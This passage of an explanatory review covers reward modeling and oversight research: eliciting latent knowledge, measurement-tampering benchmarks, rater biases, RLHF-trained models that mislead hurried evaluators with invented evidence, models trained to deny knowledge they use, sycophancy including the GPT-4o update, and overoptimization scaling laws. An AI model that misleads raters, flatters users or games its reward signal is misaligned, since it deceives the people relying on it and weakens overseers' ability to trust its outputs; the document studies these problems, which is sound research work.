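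The best alternative to ordinary fine-tuning was *mass mean shift*, which finds the difference between a network's average activations on good and bad responses and scores new responses along that direction. On a scale where the predictability rule scores 0 and full use of the model's abilities would score about 48, mass mean shift scored 12 and ordinary fine-tuning scored 4. Mass mean shift was still close to chance or worse on six of the 15 pairs. Fine-tuning was more accurate on familiar data (94% against 86%), so a developer who tested only on that data would have chosen the worse method.

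### Two answers inside one model

A reward model that outputs the wrong score may still represent the right one internally. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of this idea on models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. In the arithmetic task, Bob accepts a sum only if it equals the true total with the first digit raised by one, so he rejects 23 + 45 = 68 and accepts 23 + 45 = 78. Fine-tuning eight base models on each of 12 such tasks produced 96 "quirky" models.

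They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input, on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice's name in the prompt. On these questions, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to track either one, just as the reporter in the SmartVault could learn to translate or to simulate a human. They tested the probes on the hardest quarter of the questions, with Bob's name in the prompt.

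They measured the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, known as AUROC. Guessing gives 0.5. The best kind of probe reached 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. It therefore recovered about three quarters of the gap:

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

(The published figure, calculated from unrounded values, is 75%.) A probe trained with true labels for Bob's own prompts scored 0.862, almost as high as the 0.867 in Alice's prompts. The model's activations therefore still encoded the truth when it output Bob's mistake. Similarly, a predictor that outputs Hugh's naive approval might still contain much of the information needed to predict his informed approval.

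In the middle layers, probes usually tracked the truth, but in later layers they sometimes tracked the model's output. Reward models usually compute their score at the end of the network, so a developer looking for informed approval might do better to train a probe on the middle layers. Mallen and colleagues chose the layer without using any of Bob's questions. They picked the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on familiar data as a probe in the best layer.

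The amount recovered varied widely by task, with the best probing method overall recovering 92% of the gap on whether a city is in the Northern hemisphere but only 40% on school science questions. The quirky models also needed to track the truth for prompts that included Alice's name. A predictor trained only on Hugh's ratings would have no equivalent need on actions he can't judge, so fine-tuning might erase or distort more of the information.

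The researchers also built a detector that flags unusual patterns in the probes' outputs across layers. They fitted it only to Alice's easy questions, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Developers could use such a detector to find actions that a predictor is processing in an unfamiliar way, even if they did not know the right score.

Later work looked for knowledge that a model conceals, but did not test easy-to-hard generalization. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word from both the model's answers and its internal activations. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender,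 while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to extract the fact was to write the start of a reply and have the model continue it. These results support the view that a model's output can be a poor guide to the information it contains, though the researchers already knew the secrets.

### Measurements that all look good

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault example into a dataset of short Python programs. In each program, a vault holds a diamond, a robber tries to remove it and a protector tries to keep it there. The program then measures the greatest shine and the greatest hardness of any object in the vault, and checks whether a printout of the vault contains the word "Diamond". In some programs, all three measurements indicate that the diamond is present when it is gone. For example, a rock can match the diamond's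 hardness while altered code reports the right shine and prints the right word.

The training data has two parts. In the *trusted* set of 5,000 programs, the actions are simple and the measurements are always correct. The *untrusted* set of 20,000 programs includes more complicated actions and has no labels for whether the diamond is there. The task is to turn a model that predicts the measurements into one that detects the diamond. The trusted set corresponds to actions Hugh can judge, and the measurements correspond to what he can see.

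In the untrusted set, 40% of the programs have three positive measurements and a diamond, and 10% have three positive measurements but no diamond. A model that predicts a diamond whenever all three measurements are positive is therefore right in four out of five such cases. But the researchers measured how well a model tells real successes from fake ones, and this model does no better than chance because it gives both the same score.

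These experiments test the two rules more directly than an exam question does, because they include cases in which the visible evidence and the truth conflict. Across four datasets, including one of stories about an AI that may deceive its auditors, the researchers' methods beat simple baselines on most datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. On the diamond programs, a model could easily learn the distinction from true labels, but it was difficult to get the model to use that distinction when the trusted examples did not require it.

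### Newer models and questions without known answers

These experiments mostly used models from 2023, such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are far less capable than today's. The effect of model size or capability varied. Hase and colleagues found similar SGRs for models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, while Mallen and colleagues recovered more of the truth from more capable models. In GENIES, larger models did better when the test data merely differed from the training data, but no better on average when it was designed to expose an unintended rule. More capable models may therefore contain more information about hard actions without being more likely to use it in their ratings.

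Developers now need reward models less in the subjects where Sun and colleagues tested them. Yang, Fu and colleagues report in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) that training on automatic checks has substantially improved reasoning in mathematics and programming. They warn that in other subjects, learned scores are still proxies for what developers want, and that models may exploit them.

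The experimenters knew the answers to all the hard test cases, so they could measure success, but this left out cases with unknown answers, which matter most here. Hase and colleagues say their results may not extend to questions that almost no amount of human effort can answer reliably, such as unsolved scientific ones. Clymer and colleagues point out that a model could do well on all their tasks by imitating human judgment.

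As in Burns and colleagues' experiments, pretraining probably covered subjects much like those in the tests, but it would not cover the physics of the nanotechnology plan. Success on college questions shows that training on ratings of easy cases can bring out knowledge the raters did not supply. That makes it somewhat more plausible that a predictor would use physics it had derived itself, but it doesn't show whether a network uses what it derives in the same way as facts from its training data.

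Better tests are possible. Hase and colleagues suggest using questions that are private or written after the model's pretraining, which would rule out memorized answers. Clymer and colleagues suggest tasks where language models already outperform people, such as predicting the next word. Researchers could also train a predictor on experiments that experts can judge, then have it rate proposals whose results come in later. The informative cases would be those where the experts were confidently wrong and the predictor had enough information to be right.

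## What raters and existing reward models reward when quality is hard to see

In the easy-to-hard experiments, researchers mostly supplied correct labels, but developers usually train reward models on the choices of people who work quickly and can't always check what they read. The resulting predictor may favor the same superficial qualities as those people. It may instead give these qualities less weight, just as some student models avoided mistakes made by the smaller models that supervised them. Or it may give them more weight, if it learned what good answers tend to look like and relies on appearance even where a person would have checked more closely.

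### Errors in confident prose

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, changed the tone of language models' answers and measured how many errors people found in them. The models summarized news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. Hidden instructions told them to respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a sample of answers more carefully themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out answers where the model refused the request:

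| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Default | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The crowdworkers got the order backwards, finding the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which contained the most. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers were checking their own hypothesis on a fairly small sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a difference of 2.2% against 24.6% is hard to attribute to those limitations.

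Technical language did not have the same effect. Crowdworkers found factual errors in 5.1% of answers written in simple words and 4.4% of those in complex words, and the researchers also found fewer errors in the complex answers. This is mildly reassuring about the nanotechnology plan's vocabulary, though the crowdworkers could check the facts against a product description.

A separate group of crowdworkers rated answers for overall quality. Refusals lowered the ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less, so such ratings give a reward model only a weak training signal about what is true. Quality ratings also correlated with perceived assertiveness (0.68), but Hosking and colleagues point out that either assertive answers seem better or good answers seem more assertive.

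A search engine could have exposed most of these errors, but the crowdworkers apparently relied on an overall impression instead of checking. When the researchers showed them an answer to a different question, the crowdworkers rated it lower for factual accuracy as well as relevance, even though its facts had not changed.

### Raters with a few minutes each

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people get worse at judging a model after it is trained on human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had the passage and up to three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students who knew Python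 had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests. Readers without a time limit had already established the correct answers to the questions, and a full set of tests established whether each program worked.

The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they substituted a simple rule that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule was quite a good stand-in for naive approval. Its verdicts correlated with the raters' at 0.59, almost as closely as two raters' verdicts correlated with each other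 (0.63) and more closely than raters' verdicts correlated with whether the programs were actually correct (0.49).

After training, people approved of more answers in all three setups, while the share of correct answers barely rose:

| Training signal | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
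| Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest program tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The readers' error rates were high even at the start, given that random guessing would have produced an error rate of 50%. Many of these answers were nearly impossible to judge in the three minutes allowed per question.

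The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. It also stuck to one line of argument, while the original model might start by defending one answer and end up defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and more likely to pass the raters' own tests. One of its programs passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The raters put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests.

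Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the answers were correct. Accuracy improved, and readers accepted far fewer wrong answers than after training on the imperfect signals. But approval rose only slightly or fell, partly because this training didn't reward convincing arguments and readers were often unsure.

### A failed replication

Researchers have often cited this experiment as evidence of what ordinary training does, but its question-answering half has a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models saw only the question, the two possible answers and the argument. Without the passage, they could not reward an answer for agreeing with it. The model being trained saw a passage cut so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information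 needed to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, almost every time.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena setup, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying near chance. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

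The original researchers replied that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long documents either. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper doesn't mention this and that a developer would normally treat it as a bug. They repeated only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human raters. The programming result is less affected. About a third of the programming problems were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to follow, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

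The replication makes the experiment much weaker evidence about ordinary training, where a reward model usually has access to the material an answer is about, but arguably makes it more relevant to the nanotechnology plan. A reward model without the passage can score an argument only by how it sounds, and Hugh is in roughly the same position when he reads about covalent plasma flux resonances. The model trained against that reward model became more convincing but no more accurate. When the reward model could compare the argument with the passage, training improved accuracy considerably, even though the reward model's training data came from ordinary website users, not people marking reading tests.

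*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). After an AI assistant was trained on feedback, over 80% of its responses received the top rating, and all four kinds became more common on a benchmark of marketplace conversations. This shows that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together, but not how much of the rise comes from the evaluators' weaknesses and how much from the reward model's.

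### Plain correct answers against polished wrong ones

Studying reward models directly avoids some of these complications, because a researcher can give a model two answers and see which one scores higher. Liu and colleagues (2024) designed RM-Bench to separate correctness from style. Each item pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, and each answer is written in several styles, from short and plain to long with headings and lists. In the *normal* setting, both answers have the same style, while in the *hard* setting, the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. A judge that ignored style would do equally well in both settings.

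Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, tested a range of systems on the benchmark's chat questions. The table shows how often some of them preferred the correct answer, in percent:

| System | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| internlm2-7b-reward | 72.6 | 19.9 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 77.5 | 25.1 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 76.7 | 34.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 82.7 | 35.1 |
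| GPT-4o mini, asked to judge | 60.5 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, asked to judge | 83.7 | 50.1 |
| RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini | 86.0 | 60.2 |

The first four are conventional reward models, and all do worse than guessing in the hard setting. The 70-billion-parameter model does worse than ArmoRM, which is about a ninth of its size, so a larger network alone doesn't solve the problem.

A rough calculation shows how much these models value style. Suppose that the correct answer's lead over the wrong one varies from item to item around some average, and that the variation follows the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley-Terry formula. The average lead is then log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), in units of that variation. For internlm2-7b-reward, this gives

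normal: log(0.726 / 0.274) ≈ 0.97

hard: log(0.199 / 0.801) ≈ −1.39

Being correct is worth 0.97, and the wrong answer's extra polish is worth about two and a half times as much (0.97 + 1.39 = 2.36). For RewardAgent, being correct is worth about 1.8 and the extra polish about 1.4. These estimates assume equal variation in both settings, so only their rough proportions matter.

These scores look much like what the patched rule would produce, with the predictor rating an action on its merits and adding credit for polish. The normal score shows that internlm2-7b-reward detects correctness to some degree. The size of the credit for polish matters most when the action is one that raters could not judge, such as the nanotechnology plan. If the predictor can tell little about the plan's merits, polish will account for most of the difference between its scores for this plan and another.

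Peng and colleagues' own system, RewardAgent, adds ArmoRM's score to the results of separate checks, which a language model selects to suit the question. To check facts, the language model lists the claims on which two answers differ, writes questions about them, gathers evidence and scores each answer. Without the fact checker, the average of its normal and hard scores falls from 73.1% to 54.0%.

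By default, the fact checker gathers its evidence from what the language model already knows, and access to a search engine made the results slightly worse. GPT-4o mini therefore supplied most of the information that raised the combined system to 60.2%, even though it chose the correct answer in only 15% of hard items when asked to judge them directly. As with the "quirky" models, its direct judgments did not reflect all it knew. But someone has to know to check the claims that differ, and for a plan in an unknown field of physics, the model may have no evidence to gather.

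More recent systems do better. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 87.1% on RM-Bench for a reward model that writes out its reasons before choosing. That score covers the whole benchmark, including easier items and other subjects, so it isn't directly comparable with the scores on hard chat items.

### Are the models worse than people?

RM-Bench alone doesn't show whether reward models learned from raters to favor polish, because raters might do just as badly on the same items. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2025) directly compares people's and models' preferences between original answers and versions rewritten to exaggerate one of five features: length, structure such as lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness.

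The models preferred the exaggerated version in over 60% of cases, and their preferences conflicted with people's in about 40%. On average, the five features correlated slightly negatively with human preferences (−0.12) but moderately positively with the choices of a strong reward model (+0.36). The models seem to be more easily swayed by these features than their raters are. People can see that an answer is padded or evasive, so this gap appeared on features that raters could judge, not in cases where they lacked understanding.

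Adding training examples in which the better answer lacked the exaggerated feature modestly reduced the conflict with human preferences. This suggests that models can be trained to give such features less credit, but the developers had to know in advance which features to look for.

Flattery is a special case because people sometimes like it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes the main study, by Sharma and colleagues (2023), which found that human raters in comparisons collected by Anthropic were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs. Models trained against the resulting predictors sometimes gave less accurate answers to agree with the user.

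Sharma and colleagues wrote messages from users who believed a common misconception and had Anthropic's reward model score several replies. In 95% of cases, it preferred a well-written reply that agreed with the user to a bare statement that the user was wrong. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake to the flattering reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose flattery almost half the time. People also chose convincing flattery over the truth in a fair number of cases. The model and its raters have a similar weakness, which is worst for both where the truth is hardest to recognize. Wen and colleagues note, however, that the replies people judged came from a model explicitly instructed to deceive.

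Models can also come out about level with people. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had a language model write pairs of long factual answers and then planted errors in one answer of each pair. Three human annotators preferred the answer without planted errors 76.8% of the time when they expressed a preference, and called 18% of the comparisons a tie. Counting each tie as a coin toss, they were right about 72% of the time:

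0.82 × 76.8% + 0.18 × 50% ≈ 72%

GPT-4o was right 63% of the time when asked only for the better answer. It was right 78% of the time with longer instructions that had it write its own answer for comparison, and 80% when it also had tools for checking facts online. It did worse or slightly better than people, depending on how the researchers questioned it. GPT-4o was acting as a judge and had not trained on these annotators' ratings, so the result is better evidence of what a predictor could draw on than of what a trained reward model would output.

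Some mistakes of reward models don't resemble human ones. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) searched for them systematically in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*. They had a language model write good responses word by word, each time choosing a likely continuation that the reward model scored badly. Other AI systems still rated the resulting responses as good, but the reward model scored them below bad ones. Steering a model that had learned to write bad responses toward high scores produced the opposite mistake. They also tested how well reward models coped with padding, repetition, and harmful words that were capitalized or misspelled. A person would be unlikely to think a spelling mistake improved a harmful response. These failures are much closer to Yudkowsky's "weird squiggles" than to naive approval. Training on the mistakes found by the search made the reward models more robust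 on average, without lowering their accuracy on ordinary test pairs.

These studies suggest that ordinary reward models are often swayed more than their raters by visible features such as length and formatting, and about equally by flattery. They can do as well as people when something makes them check the facts, but having to choose the better of two answers isn't enough to make them do so.

### The right choice for the wrong reasons

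A high benchmark score may not show what a reward model relies on. Wang and colleagues tested this on models that state their reasons. They took expert comparisons from an existing dataset, broke each expert's explanation into separate points, and asked a language model to match those points with a judging model's reasons. Their measure, *rationale consistency*, is the average share of the human points that the judge recovers. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human point, so a vague reason can't count for several.

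One example asked for advertisements for a product called Tips. The ads had a 100-character limit and were to use the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress. The expert preferred response B because response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, but also noted that B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and its smaller model o3-mini both chose B. The o3 model counted the characters, identified the missing name and gave three of the expert's four points. The smaller model gave none of them, and instead cited B's emoji, clear labels and a heading that described the ads as under 100 characters.

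That heading happened to be true. The smaller model's stated reasons would have favored B just as strongly if the heading had been false, so this correct choice is weak evidence of how the model would judge an answer that describes itself falsely. Hugh has the same difficulty when a plan's author assures him that the plan is safe.

Among 19 models tested, o3-mini chose the better response about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency, or how well its reasons matched those of humans, was almost 50% lower. Even the best models gave only about 40% of the reasons that humans gave. Training a reward model only to choose correctly lowered its consistency. Wang and colleagues therefore multiplied the reward for a correct choice by a score for how well the reasons matched, so that a correct choice for unrelated reasons received no reward. Compared with training on choices alone, this method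 raised rationale consistency from 25% to 37% and accuracy on RM-Bench by 3 percentage points.

Stated reasons are imperfect evidence, because a model can state a good reason without having used it. The method also relies on people who know the right reasons. For the nanotechnology plan, Hugh could only supply the reasons that occur to someone who doesn't understand it. Training the predictor to match those reasons would bring its output closer to his naive approval.

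### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users excessively. In May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It acknowledged that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

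OpenAI's automated tests and trials with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the other results were good. The trial users were much the same kind of judge as the users who had pressed the buttons, so their approval was weak evidence that the model had learned anything good from the button presses.

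The case shows that a bias in what people reward can reach a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It also suggests that raters differ a good deal, since OpenAI's main signal apparently penalized the flattery that users' thumbs ratings encouraged. A user who presses thumbs-up is usually reacting to an answer about their own life or work, while a paid rater usually compares answers to someone else's question and has instructions to follow. Chandna and colleagues draw the same distinction. They accept that optimizing for user feedback has led production systems to mislead people, but doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how often training on paid annotators' feedback has the same effect.

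OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment isolating the thumbs signal, so its explanation of the cause is an informed judgment. Flattery was also easy to recognize once enough people had seen it. Users complained within days, which fits Christiano's expectation that people would notice when an agent trained on superficial ratings behaves badly. Nobody would notice as quickly if a model began to favor physics that looks impressive but is worthless.

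### Where the bias comes from

A reward model can learn to overrate polish from raters who overrate it, or from raters who never make a mistake. Suppose raters compare many pairs of one polished and one plain answer and always choose the correct one, and the polished answer is correct in 70% of the pairs. A reward model that can't check the facts does best by treating polish as evidence of correctness and scoring every polished answer about 0.85 higher than a plain one. A model would learn the same lead if 70% of raters preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, so the two models would score a polished wrong answer identically.

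Pretraining may also contribute to the preference for style. Clymer and colleagues' reward models seemed to favor typical text, and a network pretrained on a lot of careful, well-formatted writing may associate that style with correctness before it is trained on any ratings. GPT-4o mini was not trained as a reward model for comparisons like RM-Bench's, yet it did worse in the hard setting than any conventional reward model in the table. But its developers had also trained it on human feedback, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

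Better-informed raters would correct a bias that comes from raters' mistakes, but they would do little about a shortcut that correct ratings also support. Fixing the shortcut requires more pairs where the plain answer is right, or a predictor that can check the facts. To tell the sources apart, researchers could train two copies of one pretrained model on the same pairs of answers, one with hurried raters' choices and the other with verified correct choices, and then test both on polished wrong answers. Any bias the copies share would come from the pretrained model, the selection of pairs or the fitting, while the difference between them would measure the bias the hurried raters added.

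The studies above, the easy-to-hard experiments, and such an experiment all need test items whose correct answers somebody knows, so "hard to see" here mostly means hard for a busy person to see in a few minutes. The biases might be larger than measured for actions that no expert understands, since the predictor would have even less evidence besides appearance. They might be smaller where a predictor's scores draw on knowledge that no rater has. People will be able to judge some actions once they see the results, but a score used to choose an action is needed before then.

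## What selecting for predicted approval adds

A wrong score does harm only when someone acts on it. Arthur takes the action with the highest score, which favors actions whose scores are too high. The error in the winning score tends to grow with the number of actions he considers.

### The best of a hundred

Suppose the true quality of actions, meaning Hugh's informed approval of them, is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The predictor's score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0. Its standard deviation is 0.5 for judgeable actions and 2 for unjudgeable ones. Arthur has 100 actions of each kind to choose from.

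The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25) = 1.118 for judgeable actions and √(1 + 4) = 2.236 for unjudgeable ones. The highest of 100 normal draws averages 2.508 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring judgeable action averages about 2.80 and the highest-scoring unjudgeable one about 5.61.

To find how much of a score is quality, write X for the quality, Z for the error and S = X + Z for the score. Then look for the fraction k that leaves the remainder X − kS uncorrelated with S:

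Cov(X − kS, S) = Var(X) − k × [Var(X) + Var(Z)] = 0

k = Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)]

Because the variables are normal, the remainder's zero correlation with the score means the two are independent. The remainder therefore averages zero at every score, and actions with score s have an average quality of k × s. The *shrinkage factor* k is 1/1.25 = 0.8 for judgeable actions and 1/5 = 0.2 for unjudgeable ones.

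| Kind of action | Best score out of 100 | Shrinkage factor | True quality of that action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgeable | 2.80 | 0.8 | 2.24 |
| Unjudgeable | 5.61 | 0.2 | 1.12 |

Arthur takes the unjudgeable action and gets half the quality he could have had. Unjudgeable actions get the highest scores because their scores are more spread out, not because Arthur prefers actions Hugh can't judge. The highest-scoring of only six unjudgeable actions scores 2.83 on average, slightly more than the highest-scoring of the 100 judgeable ones, and its quality averages 0.57.

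The example assumes that unjudgeable actions are no better on average than judgeable ones. If they were better by more than 1.12, Arthur would be right to take the one with the highest score. That could happen if the AI proposing them knows much more physics than Hugh.

It also assumes that the predictor gives widely varying scores to actions about which it has little information. A predictor that had trained on correct ratings of such actions would learn to score them all close to the average, because this would reduce its loss. Training on naive approval doesn't teach this caution if Hugh is as enthusiastic about impressive vocabulary as he is about a bridge he has inspected. (If he instead gave 2 out of 10 to everything he didn't understand, Arthur would avoid these actions, including the brilliant ones.)

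More search never makes Arthur's choice worse in this example. The best of 10,000 unjudgeable actions scores 8.61 and is worth 1.72. For quality to fall as the score rises, something else has to happen, such as quality and error pulling in opposite directions. If time spent on polishing a plan is time not spent on making it work, their covariance is negative, and the factor becomes

k = [Var(X) + Cov(X, Z)] / [Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2 × Cov(X, Z)]

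When the error has a standard deviation of 2, higher-scoring actions are worse on average if the correlation between quality and error is below −0.5.

### Measuring overoptimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the founding experiment on this problem. Overoptimization means selecting so hard for a predicted score that true quality stops rising or starts to fall. Measuring it takes so many ratings that collecting them from people would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as an answer's true quality. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels.

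The researchers then selected for the proxy's score in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, they kept the highest-scoring of n answers written by a language model. In reinforcement learning, they trained the model to write higher-scoring answers.

They measured the amount of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over answers drawn from the new distribution. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for 100 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the following curves fitted the average gold score, measured from its starting value:

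best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. For example, with invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the best-of-n curve peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers, and returns to zero when d is 5. Meanwhile, the proxy's own score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

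They also derived the shrinkage factor from the previous example and noted that it can't explain the fall in the gold score, since under its assumptions quality always rises with the proxy score. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in training, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

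Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the gold score declined less. More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons improved results substantially, but going through the same 2,000 four times made no difference. A larger language model gained less from selection because its answers were already better, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same as for a smaller model.

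Some newer methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality and found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too, so removing the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization.

### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If K is the permitted KL divergence and M the number of comparisons, the greatest achievable improvement grows roughly as

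√(min(log M, K))

The reasoning resembles the best-of-100 example. The highest of n normal draws is at most about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and a divergence of K allows about as much selection as choosing from e^K answers. But M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, in this model, provide no information about any others. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the comparisons provide no useful information to guide further selection.

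The test of the formula used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). When the labels had no noise, the predicted dependence on M explained 97–99% of the variation in the best gold score. A curve in log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

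The curve also fitted well when noise changed about a third of the labels, but this noise was random, so the labels still favored the better answer on average.

### When the labels themselves are wrong

In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the question is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, the top answer was a description of a tornado. The proxy scored it higher than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23), but the gold model scored it much lower (−0.34 against 0.48), which is overoptimization as they define it. Out of 30,000, the top answer was about potholes. The gold model gave it 0.55, so in this experiment it counts as a better answer than the sponge.

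The gold model's labels are right by definition, even on answers nobody would understand. The proxy goes wrong only because it has limited data and capacity, so more labels bring it closer to the truth, whereas more labels from Hugh on plans he doesn't understand only bring a predictor closer to his naive approval. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out this kind of error in the labels themselves, and they mention the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

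In the best-of-100 example, the error for unjudgeable actions has a variance of 4. Suppose 1 of this comes from the predictor's imperfect imitation of Hugh, and 3 from the difference between his naive and informed approval. Unlimited ratings would remove the first part, raising the shrinkage factor from 0.2 to 0.25 and the winner's true quality from 1.12 to 1.25. If all of the variance had come from imperfect imitation, unlimited ratings would have raised the winner's true quality to 2.51.

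Selection can also turn a moderate bias among raters into a strong one in the agent. If 70% of raters prefer the confident wrong answer to the hesitant right one, a reward model scores it 0.85 higher. Suppose a language model initially gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and the right one otherwise. Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a penalty from the score, equal to λ times the KL divergence from the initial model. Ideally, training then multiplies each answer's initial probability by exp(score / λ) and rescales. The wrong answer's share rises from 10% to 21% with λ = 1, and to 88% with λ = 0.2, well above the 70% of raters who prefer it.

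*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes how selecting for predicted approval affects answers that agree with a user's opinion. Selection amplifies a bias toward agreement only if the learned reward already has that bias, which reflects the raters' own. When selection is weak, the raters' average bias determines whether agreement increases or decreases, but when selection is strong, a few answers with exceptionally high scores can reverse the direction. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) shows that collecting more experience during training doesn't remove a systematic bias, because averaging over more trajectories (recorded runs of the agent) reduces only the random error in the training signal.

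An experiment that combined limited data with ignorant raters would need three scores for every action. An informed judge's score would serve as the true quality. A naive judge, who agrees with the informed judge on easy actions but lacks information or skill on hard ones, would provide the training labels. Proxies trained on different numbers of these labels would provide the third score. An agent would then search easy and hard actions for high proxy scores, and the researchers would record all three scores and how often the agent chose a hard action. More labels should close the gap between the proxy and the naive judge but not the gap between the naive and informed judges. More search should lead the agent to choose hard actions more often.

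Parts of this experiment have been done. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* probably comes closest, since it follows a systematic bias from the raters into the reward and then through optimization. Wen and colleagues' programming study compared human approval with a full set of tests, but it trained on a fixed rule instead of a learned predictor, so it can't show the effect of more labels.

### Several reward models at once

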